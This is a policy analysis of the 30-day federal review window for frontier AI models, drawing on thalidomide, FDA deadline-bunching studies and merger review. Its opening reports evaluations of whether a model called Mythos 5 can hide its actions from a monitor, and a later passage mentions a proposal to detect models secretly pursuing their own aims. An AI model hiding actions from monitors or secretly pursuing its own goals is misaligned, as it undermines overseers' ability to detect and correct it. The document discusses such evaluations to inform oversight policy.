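In two tests of whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor, Mythos 5 at first scored below Mythos Preview. After researchers optimised its prompts automatically or trained it on successful examples, it came close to the score Mythos Preview had reached without such help. A reviewer with time only for the first round of testing would have underestimated Mythos 5's ability to hide its actions.

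The gain in measured capability from extra days of evaluation depends on the task, the model and how good the first attempt at elicitation was, so these results don't give someone setting a time limit a general rule for predicting it.

### What a short test can and cannot establish

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, and a short test can often produce one. Testers still have to rule out cheating, as the 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. ExploitBench does this by replaying parts of each attack with the computer's memory rearranged, so a model can't pass by reusing an address it found by luck.

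A short test cannot show that a capability is absent. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set the limit. It concluded that it would first have to develop more hard tasks. Running the same tasks for longer would not have helped.

Evaluators who conclude that a model falls short of a danger threshold therefore rely partly on indirect evidence. METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Evaluators can also compare a model with an earlier one. Anthropic could argue that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below its threshold for automated AI research because a more capable earlier model had been below it. The EU's code similarly lets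 a developer skip outside evaluation if a model is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed.

Such a comparison needs much less testing, but it doesn't work for a model stronger than all earlier ones. Anthropic had to assess Mythos 5 directly for that reason. The US framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, so reviewers will often have no stronger, already tested model to compare them with.

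Reviewers who report finding no dangerous capability should state how many attempts they made, which tools they used and what limits they worked under. Officials can then judge whether a determined attacker could easily do more.

### Is 30 days enough?

Klaas Meinke argued for 30 days on the grounds that the risks are "known categories". He also told SC Media that these evaluations are "fairly straightforward" once a framework exists, and that evaluators then have to apply it efficiently. He is right about much of the work. Evaluators had many of the cyber tests ready before Mythos 5 arrived, and METR reached preliminary findings on one model in ten days.

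But testers can know about a type of risk and still lack a way to measure it. Hacking was a familiar risk when the British institute began work on Fable's safeguards, but the institute had to adapt its methods substantially because the model could now carry out long tasks by itself. In the same article, John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCOUNTER, called 30 days a reasonable starting point. He thought the bigger question was what officials wanted to learn, since technical tests don't show how attackers would use a model at scale.

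On this evidence, 30 days is enough to run established tests on a new model if access and software are ready on the first day. The tests and a preliminary report would take about two to three weeks, leaving the rest of the window to fix a problem and check the fix. If testers have to develop a new method, 30 days is probably too short, because by the EU's benchmark that work alone would take nearly the whole window. Trials with human participants would fit only if officials recruited the participants beforehand. These are rough estimates from a small number of cases, most of which covered only some of the risks.

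In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations objects more broadly that frontier systems "do not have fixed capability ceilings". He argues that a model that seems unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool once someone builds it into an automated system with access to real infrastructure.

In 2026, OpenAI tested an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

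Nguyen's objection applies to a 90-day window almost as much as to a 30-day one, because testers can't try every tool and setting in either. It is a better argument for a gradual release, with monitoring and the power to pause, than for more days of testing beforehand. Some evidence also accumulates before a model is finished. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post by a writer at Apollo Research, proposes that outsiders examine earlier versions of a model, the tasks it trained on and how the developer responded to warning signs. It argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect whether it secretly pursues its own aims. To see this evidence as it emerges, reviewers would need access during training, well before the present 30 days begin.

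## Choosing what happens when the time runs out

Some reviews will still be unfinished when the window ends, however well officials choose its length. A longer window would make this rarer, but the default outcome would still determine who bears the consequences. If the developer may release the model without a decision, the public bears the risk of whatever reviewers had not yet checked, and a developer with something to hide gains by answering questions slowly. If the developer must wait for a decision, it loses sales, its competitors gain time, and the agency has little reason to hurry.

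The history of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, shows how much can depend on the default. An American company applied to sell it when drug applications took effect automatically unless the FDA stepped in.

### The drug law of 1938

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials postponed that date in writing, to the 180th day at the latest. To block a drug, officials had to offer the company a hearing and issue a refusal before the application took effect.

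Missing the deadline shifted the burden of proof from the company to the FDA. Before the application took effect, officials could refuse it without proving that the drug was dangerous, either because the company's tests were inadequate or because they had too little information to judge the drug's safety. Afterwards, they could suspend the application only after offering another hearing, and only if new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or the application contained a false statement.

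Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who handled thalidomide, described the effect on the staff in a memoir published by the FDA. On the 59th day after an application arrived, reviewers got a reminder to make sure a letter had gone out if anything worried them. She understood that the agency had once let the 60 days pass by accident. In 1960 it had only seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing drugs, according to an article in the FDA's magazine (Bren 2001).

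### Kelsey and thalidomide

By 1960 thalidomide was on sale across Europe and in many other countries. The William S. Merrell Company applied on 12 September 1960 to sell it in the United States as Kevadon, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

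Kelsey reviewed the application with a chemist and another pharmacologist, and all three found problems. Many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials, and the long-term toxicity studies were too short. Animals tolerated huge doses but absorbed little of the drug. The reviewers worried that an illness or another medicine might increase absorption and make the drug toxic.

As the deadline approached, Kelsey asked her friend Barbara Moulton, an FDA whistleblower, for advice. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Moulton told her she could call the application incomplete instead of approving or rejecting it. Kelsey did so by letter on 10 November, the 59th day. The FDA treated an incomplete application as withdrawn, so the 60 days began again when the company resubmitted it. The act's timing clause mentions postponement but not restarts. Reviewers had to list specific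 faults, and Kelsey recalled that they thought it unfair to hold back an objection for the next round.

Merrell had hoped to sell Kevadon by Christmas, when sedatives sold best. Its representative, Joseph Murray, called repeatedly and brought new data to a meeting in December. In January he complained to Kelsey's superiors, but they kept her on the case.

In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. Murray called several times that month without mentioning the letter. When Kelsey asked him about it on 23 February, he admitted he had seen it. About a week earlier, he had written urgently to the drug's British distributor about it. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent but, as Kelsey remembered it, could not establish anything.

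The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because a drug that could harm an adult within a few months might harm a fetus over nine. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy and offered a warning label instead of a new study. On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, almost 18 months after filing it, although the review had a 60-day limit.

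Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, by the estimate Bren gives. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, and in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. The others came from Merrell's distribution of the drug for research, which reached more than 1,000 doctors and nearly 20,000 patients. The review clock applied only to sales, so Kelsey's letters did nothing to stop the research distribution.

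### If the clock could not have restarted

If the FDA had not acted, Merrell could have started selling Kevadon on 11 November 1960. The one postponement the act allowed would have moved the date to 11 March 1961. By then the FDA knew about the nerve damage, but the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz did not identify thalidomide as the cause of the birth defects until November 1961.

The FDA could lawfully have refused Kevadon in March for lack of adequate tests. It would have had to defend that refusal at a hearing and perhaps in court, against a company that could point to years of sales in Europe. It might instead have approved the drug with a warning about nerve damage, which Merrell was willing to print. Americans could then have bought the drug for more than eight months before the news came from Germany. Even then, the FDA would have had to offer a hearing before suspending it.

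Thalidomide is famous because it turned out to be dangerous. If a reviewer had used the same letters to delay a harmless medicine for 18 months, few people would have heard of it. The case is therefore weak evidence that reviewers usually restart the clock for good reasons, though it is still strong evidence against combining a short review window with automatic approval.

### What Congress changed in 1962

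The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) changed the default in October 1962, so that a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the application or offer a hearing on it. The hearing and the final order had their own time limits, and the company could appeal a refusal to a federal court. The amendments also let the head of the FDA's parent department suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug posed an "imminent hazard", and hold the hearing afterwards.

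The FDA now had three times as long to review a drug, and missing the deadline no longer put the drug on the market. When a review was slow, patients and companies had to wait. The 29-month reviews of the late 1980s took place under this default, and shortening them took industry fees and performance goals.

### What unsure reviewers do under each default

US merger agencies can still sue after the review period ends, so a reviewer who is unsure about a deal can let it through and return to it later. But merged companies are difficult to separate, so the cautious choice is to demand more documents, which keeps the deal on hold.

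The European Commission risks more by staying silent, because its silence counts as clearance. Officials who are still unsure near the end of the first stage have a strong reason to declare serious doubts and open the second. At the end of that stage they must clear or prohibit the merger, with reasons that will stand up in court. Accepting changes to the deal can be easier to defend than either decision.

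If the FDA misses a review deadline today, the applicant still cannot sell the drug, so an unsure reviewer can wait. A late decision hurts the agency's published record of meeting deadlines, but approving a harmful drug can lead to congressional hearings and press criticism. A reviewer can avoid that risk and still meet the deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies.

If CFIUS members still disagree when an investigation ends, they can send the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. This prevents officials from delaying a hard case indefinitely and gives the decision to someone voters can hold responsible. It also encourages officials to settle what they can among themselves, since few departments want to bring the President a case they cannot explain. But the President has less time to study the technical evidence, and lobbying may have more influence, as Trump's last-minute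 decision not to sign the AI order in May suggests.

### For and against automatic clearance

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls for AI review to have a maximum length and a "default to release at expiration". To restrict a model for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and give its reasons. Officials could also attach conditions to a release or delay it for a limited time to gather more evidence, but they would have to explain each decision in writing.

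This default is attractive because an agency cannot block a product by doing nothing. The agency has to concentrate its staff on the doubtful cases, and a developer can promise customers a release date. If officials stall, the developer does not have to sue them to get an answer.

The main objection is that people take silence as evidence of safety. During the thalidomide review, Murray argued that doctors in Europe would have noticed any problem in pregnancy because so many people used the drug. Meanwhile, a German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected a link between the drug and birth defects and wrote to American medical centres to ask about similar cases. Only one centre, in Cincinnati, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so the low number persuaded him that the drug was not to blame.

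AI customers could make a similar mistake. De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say their models had completed the 30-day review. If the results are secret and companies can release a model when the time runs out, customers cannot tell whether the reviewers found no problems or ran out of time. The government could avoid this by announcing whether the reviewers had finished, without publishing their findings.

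Automatic clearance also rewards companies for withholding bad news until the deadline passes. The 1938 act allowed the FDA to suspend a drug over a false statement, but Murray had not mentioned the report of nerve damage. A rule for AI should also cover omissions.

A mistaken clearance does less harm if officials can reverse it quickly. Withdrawing a closed model can prevent further attacks, though it can't undo those already carried out. Because an open model can't be withdrawn after release, it would be reasonable to let a closed model go ahead when the time runs out but require explicit approval for an open one, if the review covers open models at all.

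### The legal need for prompt decisions

US courts are suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require official permission to publish something. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a mandatory licence for AI models could count as one under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but probably not its weights, the numbers learned in training. They advise legislators to assume strong protection anyway.

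A licensing scheme would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Decisions would need to be prompt because an agency that never answers has in practice refused, without giving the developer a decision to appeal. A scheme in which a missed deadline had no consequence would therefore be open to legal challenge, unless the developer could quickly get a court to order an answer.

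The 1962 drug law lists grounds for refusal, sets time limits and allows appeals. But it lets the FDA refuse a drug because the company's evidence is insufficient, whereas an AI licence might put the burden of proof on the government. Who bears that burden could decide many cases, since a short test can rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Courts might not require these safeguards for a licence that is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon examines what the model writes, so a court might well see it as regulating content.

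Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to create the licence, because courts now expect clear statutory authority for rules of such economic and political importance. Its standards would also be hard to keep current, because White House reviews and public comment can add about eight months to a significant new rule, and leading developers may release two more models in that time. Mark and Scher urge Congress to exempt AI rules from much of that process.

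### The default under Executive Order 14409

The order sets no default outcome for when the 30 days run out. Because the review is voluntary, a developer may then lawfully release its model even if the reviewers have not finished. The government can still intervene with export controls, as it did against Fable 5. If officials still have concerns when the 30 days end, the developer has to guess whether the government would intervene again.

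This comes closest to the default in US merger control, where a deal can close once the time runs out but the agencies can still challenge it. But merger agencies have to persuade a judge to block a deal, whereas the Commerce Department imposed the export controls itself. Officials who are unsure on day 30 can also ask the developer to wait. An informal request, like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, is easy to make and leaves the developer no formal decision to appeal.

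A written default would give developers little certainty unless it also limited the use of export controls after the review deadline. Congress could, for example, allow officials to restrict a reviewed model only on evidence they did not have during the review. On its own, that rule would repeat a weakness of the 1938 drug law, which made it hard to act after the deadline on doubts that predated it. The rule would therefore need an emergency exception like the one Congress added in 1962, with a prompt hearing after the restriction took effect.

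## Checking whether a deadline will rush decisions: the evidence from drug approval

After 1962 a drug company had to wait for the FDA's answer, and the agency lost little by giving it late. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) gave the FDA a financial reason to finish on time. Researchers have long debated whether reviewers rush to meet the dates they promised, and whether patients suffer when they do. Drug approval is useful for studying this question because outsiders can eventually check the decisions. If reviewers missed a danger, the drug may later get a severe warning or leave the market.

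### Fees in exchange for dates

Under the first goals, by 1997 the FDA was to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. A priority drug either treats a disease that has no satisfactory treatment or improves significantly on what is available. When Congress renewed the fees in 1997, the goal for standard applications became ten months. The FDA had to meet it for 30 percent of those applications in fiscal 1999 and for 90 percent by fiscal 2002.

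The goal dates are only performance goals, but most researchers call them deadlines, and reviewers had reason to treat them that way because so much money was at stake. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) explains that the fee programme ends every five years unless Congress renews it, and that the FDA risked losing it if it missed the goals. The FDA's drug centre had grown from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly because of the fees. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

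The typical approval time fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months after the act. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) attribute about two-thirds of the decline between 1991 and 2002 to PDUFA, with most of its effect coming in the first five years. The deadlines were not the only cause, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, and Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff.

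Under the FDA's goals, a review due in 12 months counts as on time whether it ends in month four or month 12, and as a miss whether it takes 13 months or 20. The agency therefore has a strong reason to finish such a review in the last weeks before the deadline and a much weaker one to finish it soon afterwards.

### How approvals bunched before the goal date

Approvals piled up just before the goal dates, a pattern known as deadline bunching. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug that was still waiting. By their estimates, a priority drug under the six-month goal was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the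 eighth. Before PDUFA, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

The standard drugs provide stronger evidence because their goal changed from 12 months to ten. Under the 12-month goal, approvals peaked in month 12 and had dropped sharply by month 14. Under the ten-month goal, they peaked in month ten, but the drop afterwards was less clear. The estimate for month 11 was about half that for month ten, though the difference could have been due to chance. It is hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would have moved the peak by two months just as the rules changed, so the goals clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions.

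Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that the FDA did not approve, partly because the agency does not publish consistent data on them. So their study misses the other way the FDA can meet a goal, which is to send the company a letter listing the application's faults. This returns the work to the company with less risk to the agency's reputation. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks and Shamsuddin, 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved only half when companies first submitted them, and another 71 after one or more resubmissions, with a median delay of 435 days. If reviewers sent some of those letters because time was short, the harm would be needless delay, which a count of unsafe drugs would miss.

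### The 2008 study and its correction

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues linked the bunching to drug safety in their 2007 paper. In March 2008, he published figures on the link with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a goal date, 14 percent later received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The drugs approved near a goal date included the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the cholesterol drug Baycol, withdrawn in 2001 because it damaged muscles.

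The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Janet Woodcock, its director of drug evaluation, rejected the idea that the dates affected safety. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes her as saying, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready." Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date. If he was right, Carpenter had treated ordinary approvals as unusual ones. Yet in Carpenter's own data, only 88 of 314 drugs, or 28 percent, were near the date. The two men may have been counting differently, since Carpenter measured time from the first submission and a resubmitted application gets a new goal date.

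Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, sent the journal a letter disputing the data. In his reply, Carpenter accepted some of their corrections. He admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings", but said the FDA had missed many too. He also released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In his revised count, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the goal date had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

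The finding held after the revision, but it was weaker. The revised percentages imply that the odds of a severe problem were about 3.4 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline (95 percent confidence interval about 1.5 to 8), compared with about 5 times as high in the original percentages. The revised comparison depends on roughly 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other, so correcting a handful of records could change it considerably.

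### The 2012 follow-up

Carpenter and new co-authors returned to the question in the 2012 paper, also peer-reviewed, in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, counting a drug as near the deadline if the FDA approved it in the month of the goal date or the month before. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The table gives their odds ratios, with approximate intervals calculated from their published standard errors.

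| Later event | Odds ratio for approval near the goal date | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A form of the drug, such as one dosage, discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The interval for withdrawals is very wide because so few drugs are withdrawn, and the result for discontinued forms could easily be due to chance. Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 70 percent more safety alerts, in a smaller sample of 247 drugs.

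Carpenter and colleagues suspect that haste does most damage at the end of a review, when officials consult outside experts and settle the wording of the label. The label tells doctors the dose, the warnings and who should not take the drug, so a rushed label can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under PDUFA were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Committee review seemed rarer still for approvals near the goal date, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

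Outside pressure also grows as the deadline approaches. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups all "start to weigh in", Carpenter said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Everyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, but a mistake on a label may take years to come to light, and by then it is hard to show that an extra month of review would have prevented it.

### Hard cases and hurried ones

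A difficult drug takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided near the goal date, and it may also be more dangerous. Suppose reviewers never hurry. They approve 200 straightforward drugs early, and 4 percent of these later cause serious problems. They approve another 100 drugs, which raise difficult questions, in the final two months before the goal date, and 12 percent of these cause serious problems. The drugs approved near the date are three times as likely to cause serious problems as the others, even though reviewers did not rush them.

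If drugs approved just before the deadline were riskier only because they were harder cases, drugs approved after it should be at least as risky, since the hardest cases should run late. In their 2007 paper, Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the deadline fared substantially differently from both very early and late approvals, and in the 2008 study the last-minute drugs had the worst record. This supports haste as an explanation. But many late applications had gone back to the company and returned with new data before approval, so reviewers had more evidence as well as more time.

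FDA economists remained unconvinced. In their comment *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 paper had left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and choosing their own variables, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

In a later, separate study, FDA staff used the agency's internal records to follow 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*). By July 2016, 30 had received new black-box warnings and 11 had been withdrawn. Neither the timing of approval within the review window nor the size of the clinical trials predicted either outcome. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely to receive a new warning, but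 rushed review may not be the reason. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, noted in its report on the study that doctors accept more risk in a drug for a serious disease.

Schick and Miller's team concluded that reviewers probably could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. If so, a few more weeks with the same file would not have helped. That conclusion is plausible for rare side effects, which trials are too small to reveal, but less so for a wrong dose or an omitted warning. The FDA has better records than outside researchers, but it also has an interest in the answer. Its study included only 41 warnings and withdrawals, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

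### Month-ends, year-ends and holidays

A better test would use a date that makes reviewers want to finish but is unrelated to how difficult the drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, used calendar dates such as the end of the year. Drug regulators' official targets count the days from an application, and the FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so neither gives reviewers a reason to finish in December in particular.

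December was nevertheless the busiest month for drug approvals. From 1980 to 2016, the FDA made 15 percent of its approvals then, about twice the average for other months. Regulators in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea made 21 percent of theirs in December. In the US, approvals were also about 45 percent more common in the last ten days of a month than in the first or middle ten. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a break or the start of a new period.

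Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the US and the EU. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar increase in the US and a smaller one in the EU. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the US but not in the EU. The December effect was larger in years when more of the year's approvals came in December. In the US, a rise of nine percentage points in December's share of approvals went with about 10 percent more reports per December drug.

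Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were leaving their hardest cases until the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not been under review for unusually long. The effect remained after adjusting for the disease, priority status and market size. Market size matters because a popular drug gets more reports even if it is safe.

They also tested whether companies timed their weakest applications to get a hurried December review. To do so, a company would submit a standard application in February or a priority one in June. Drugs with those filing dates were no riskier than others, so companies did not seem to be doing this.

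However, this last test leaves open the possibility that some drugs approved in December were riskier because they were harder to evaluate, not because the FDA rushed. If drugs due in December were no riskier, the extra risk must have come mainly from drugs due at other times but approved in December. The FDA may have hurried some of those through early, but others were presumably overdue, and overdue drugs are often hard to evaluate. Drugs approved in December had not spent unusually long under review, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study's design is still stronger than a simple comparison of early and late approvals, because the date of a holiday doesn't depend on how hard a drug is to evaluate.

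Hurried officials approve drugs instead of refusing them, even though a harmful drug can damage their reputations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that timing explains this. An approval counts as output immediately, and a refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, but the harm from a bad approval usually appears years later. Even an official who fears a scandal can therefore find it easier to approve a drug in the last week of December.

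Their estimate of how many deaths result is much less certain. Regulators in the US and EU approved about 77 drugs each December, and other drugs averaged about 1,200 adverse reports each. If the December drugs draw 20 percent more, that adds about 18,500 reports. About 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions produce figures as high as 9,000. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible, and the calculation leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a hurried review might even do good overall if regulators are usually too cautious, but they point out that nobody would choose to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be ready in December.

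### Fast reviews and last-minute reviews

A review can be short without being rushed, if the application is clear and the reviewers finish early. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured review speed and closeness to the deadline separately. It followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. Almost a third had at least one later safety event: a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or an FDA safety communication.

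Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events (95 percent interval 1.2 to 3.1). Those that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others (0.46, interval 0.24 to 0.87), so speed in itself does not appear dangerous. The most likely reason for the lower rate is that reviewers can deal quickly with a good application for a well-understood drug. This also suggests that some of the extra risk near the deadline comes from difficult applications.

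Downing and colleagues counted 123 events, far more than Carpenter had, so a few errors in the records would affect their results less. But only three of the events were withdrawals, and another 59 were safety communications, which can be about milder problems. Their study is therefore firmer evidence of a difference, though the typical problem in it was less serious.

They also found more than twice the rate of events after "accelerated approval", which is easy to confuse with a short review. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* explains that under this procedure the FDA accepts earlier signs that a drug works, such as a laboratory measure, and requires further studies after approval. Reviewers therefore have less evidence when they decide, however long the review takes.

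Several studies found little or no sign that drugs became more dangerous after PDUFA. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, looked at withdrawals. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the act. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, found no link between review time and serious adverse events once they adjusted for other features of the drugs. However, *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes a study that did find a link, and adds that the risk has to be weighed against the benefits.

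These results conflict less with Carpenter's than they seem to. PDUFA brought extra reviewers and goal dates. The extra reviewers could have made most reviews better while the dates made the last-minute ones worse, leaving the average about the same. A comparison of all drugs before and after 1992 would not show this, and neither would a comparison of short reviews with long ones, because last-minute reviews are fairly long. The studies also use different measures of harm. Some use withdrawals, which are serious but rare. Others use adverse reports, which are plentiful but depend on how many people take a drug and how carefully doctors report problems.

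The disagreement between Carpenter and the FDA's economists is harder to reconcile, because they studied the same question in overlapping groups of drugs. It stems from disputed records, the choice of variables and the small number of serious events. In a separate analysis with more events, Downing's team found a smaller effect than Carpenter did. Someone designing a time limit could reasonably plan for last-minute decisions to be up to twice as likely to need correcting, though haste may account for only part of that difference. The sevenfold figure for withdrawals is too uncertain to use for planning.

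### How the FDA repaired its clock

The FDA has changed its review clock in ways that take some pressure off the final weeks. The 60-day filing check lets staff turn away an incomplete application before they spend the review window on it. When important new data arrive late, the three-month extension for a major amendment means reviewers don't have to either rush through the data or refuse the drug and start another cycle. Around the time of Carpenter's 2008 paper, the agency also became less strict about meeting its goals.

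In 2012 a new review programme started the clock for novel drugs at the end of the filing check, which had previously used up two of the ten months. The goal for a standard review is still ten months, but the FDA now has about 12 months from submission, as it did under the original 1992 goal. In 2024 the median time from submission to approval was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. The FDA still missed its goal dates for six of the 55 novel drugs it approved in 2023, according to AgencyIQ's *CDER’s latest novel drug approvals report*.

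The drugs in Carpenter's, Downing's and the FDA economists' studies all came before this change, so the results apply to a shorter deadline than today's. The extra two months should have reduced the harm if haste caused it, but last-minute approvals should look as risky as before if the cause was difficult drugs. Repeating Downing's study with drugs approved since 2012 would help show which explanation is right.

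The FDA has since moved in the opposite direction for a few favoured drugs. Its national priority vouchers, introduced in 2025, promise a decision in one to two months, before anyone knows how hard the review will be. The good record of short reviews in Downing's study offers little reassurance about the vouchers, because the study counted any review of less than 200 days as short, including priority reviews that used their full six months.

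As of late 2026, it is also too soon to judge the vouchers on safety. In Downing's study, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Researchers can use the early record to check whether the FDA meets its promised dates and how often it has to extend them, but they will need several more years to tell whether the approvals were sound.

### What applies to AI review

The drug evidence suggests that a time limit can change reviewers' behaviour even when missing it has no legal effect. No fees are tied to the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409, but a developer's launch date can create similar pressure because customers and investors are waiting. Officials should expect many reviews to end close to day 30, including some they could have finished earlier. They should also expect a rush before holidays and at the end of the year, which would happen even without a time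 limit.

Rushing is likely to do the most damage to the last steps of a review. In a drug review, these are settling the label and getting outside advice. In an AI review, they would be testing the developer's fixes, agreeing on safeguards and recording what the tests did not cover. A reviewer who is behind schedule can skip any of these, and the omission may not be obvious on the day of release.

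The effect sizes from drug approval do not apply to AI review. Carpenter counted an approval as last-minute if it came in the final two months before the deadline, which is twice as long as the whole AI review window. By that measure, every AI review decision would be last-minute, and there would be no early decisions to compare them with.

Haste could also do more harm in an AI review. An FDA reviewer who runs short of time still has a complete application, but reads it less carefully. AI reviewers produce much of the evidence themselves, so running short of time would leave them with fewer test results. The FDA can also send back an application it has not finished reviewing, an option the order does not give AI reviewers.

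On the other hand, some mistakes about AI may be discovered sooner, because users can start attacking a model's safeguards on the day of release. This helps with misuse that someone notices, but much less with a capability that testers missed and attackers use quietly.

AI officials will probably not be able to learn from outcomes the way drug researchers have tried to. More than 300 drugs and 15 years of approvals did not settle the argument between Carpenter and the FDA, and far fewer frontier models come out each year. Much of that argument is about which drugs were difficult to review in the first place, which nobody can now reconstruct with confidence. AI reviewers could avoid this problem by recording how difficult each model looks on the first day of its review, before they know the outcome.

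## Deciding when the clock starts and who may stop it: the evidence from merger review

Once a drug company has applied, the FDA largely controls the pace of the review. Merging companies have much more influence over theirs. They choose when to file, how quickly to answer questions and whether to give officials time beyond the legal limit. Merger reviews have short, legally binding time limits, but reviews of the most worrying deals last many times longer.

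### One deal from filing to lawsuit

In the United States, both companies send forms to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department (DOJ). In 2026 a deal usually needs a filing only if the buyer would end up holding more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares and assets, as Collins explains in *Merger Antitrust Law* (2026), the notes for a Georgetown University course. After the companies file, the agencies have 30 days to agree which of them will handle the deal, look into it and decide whether it needs a full investigation.

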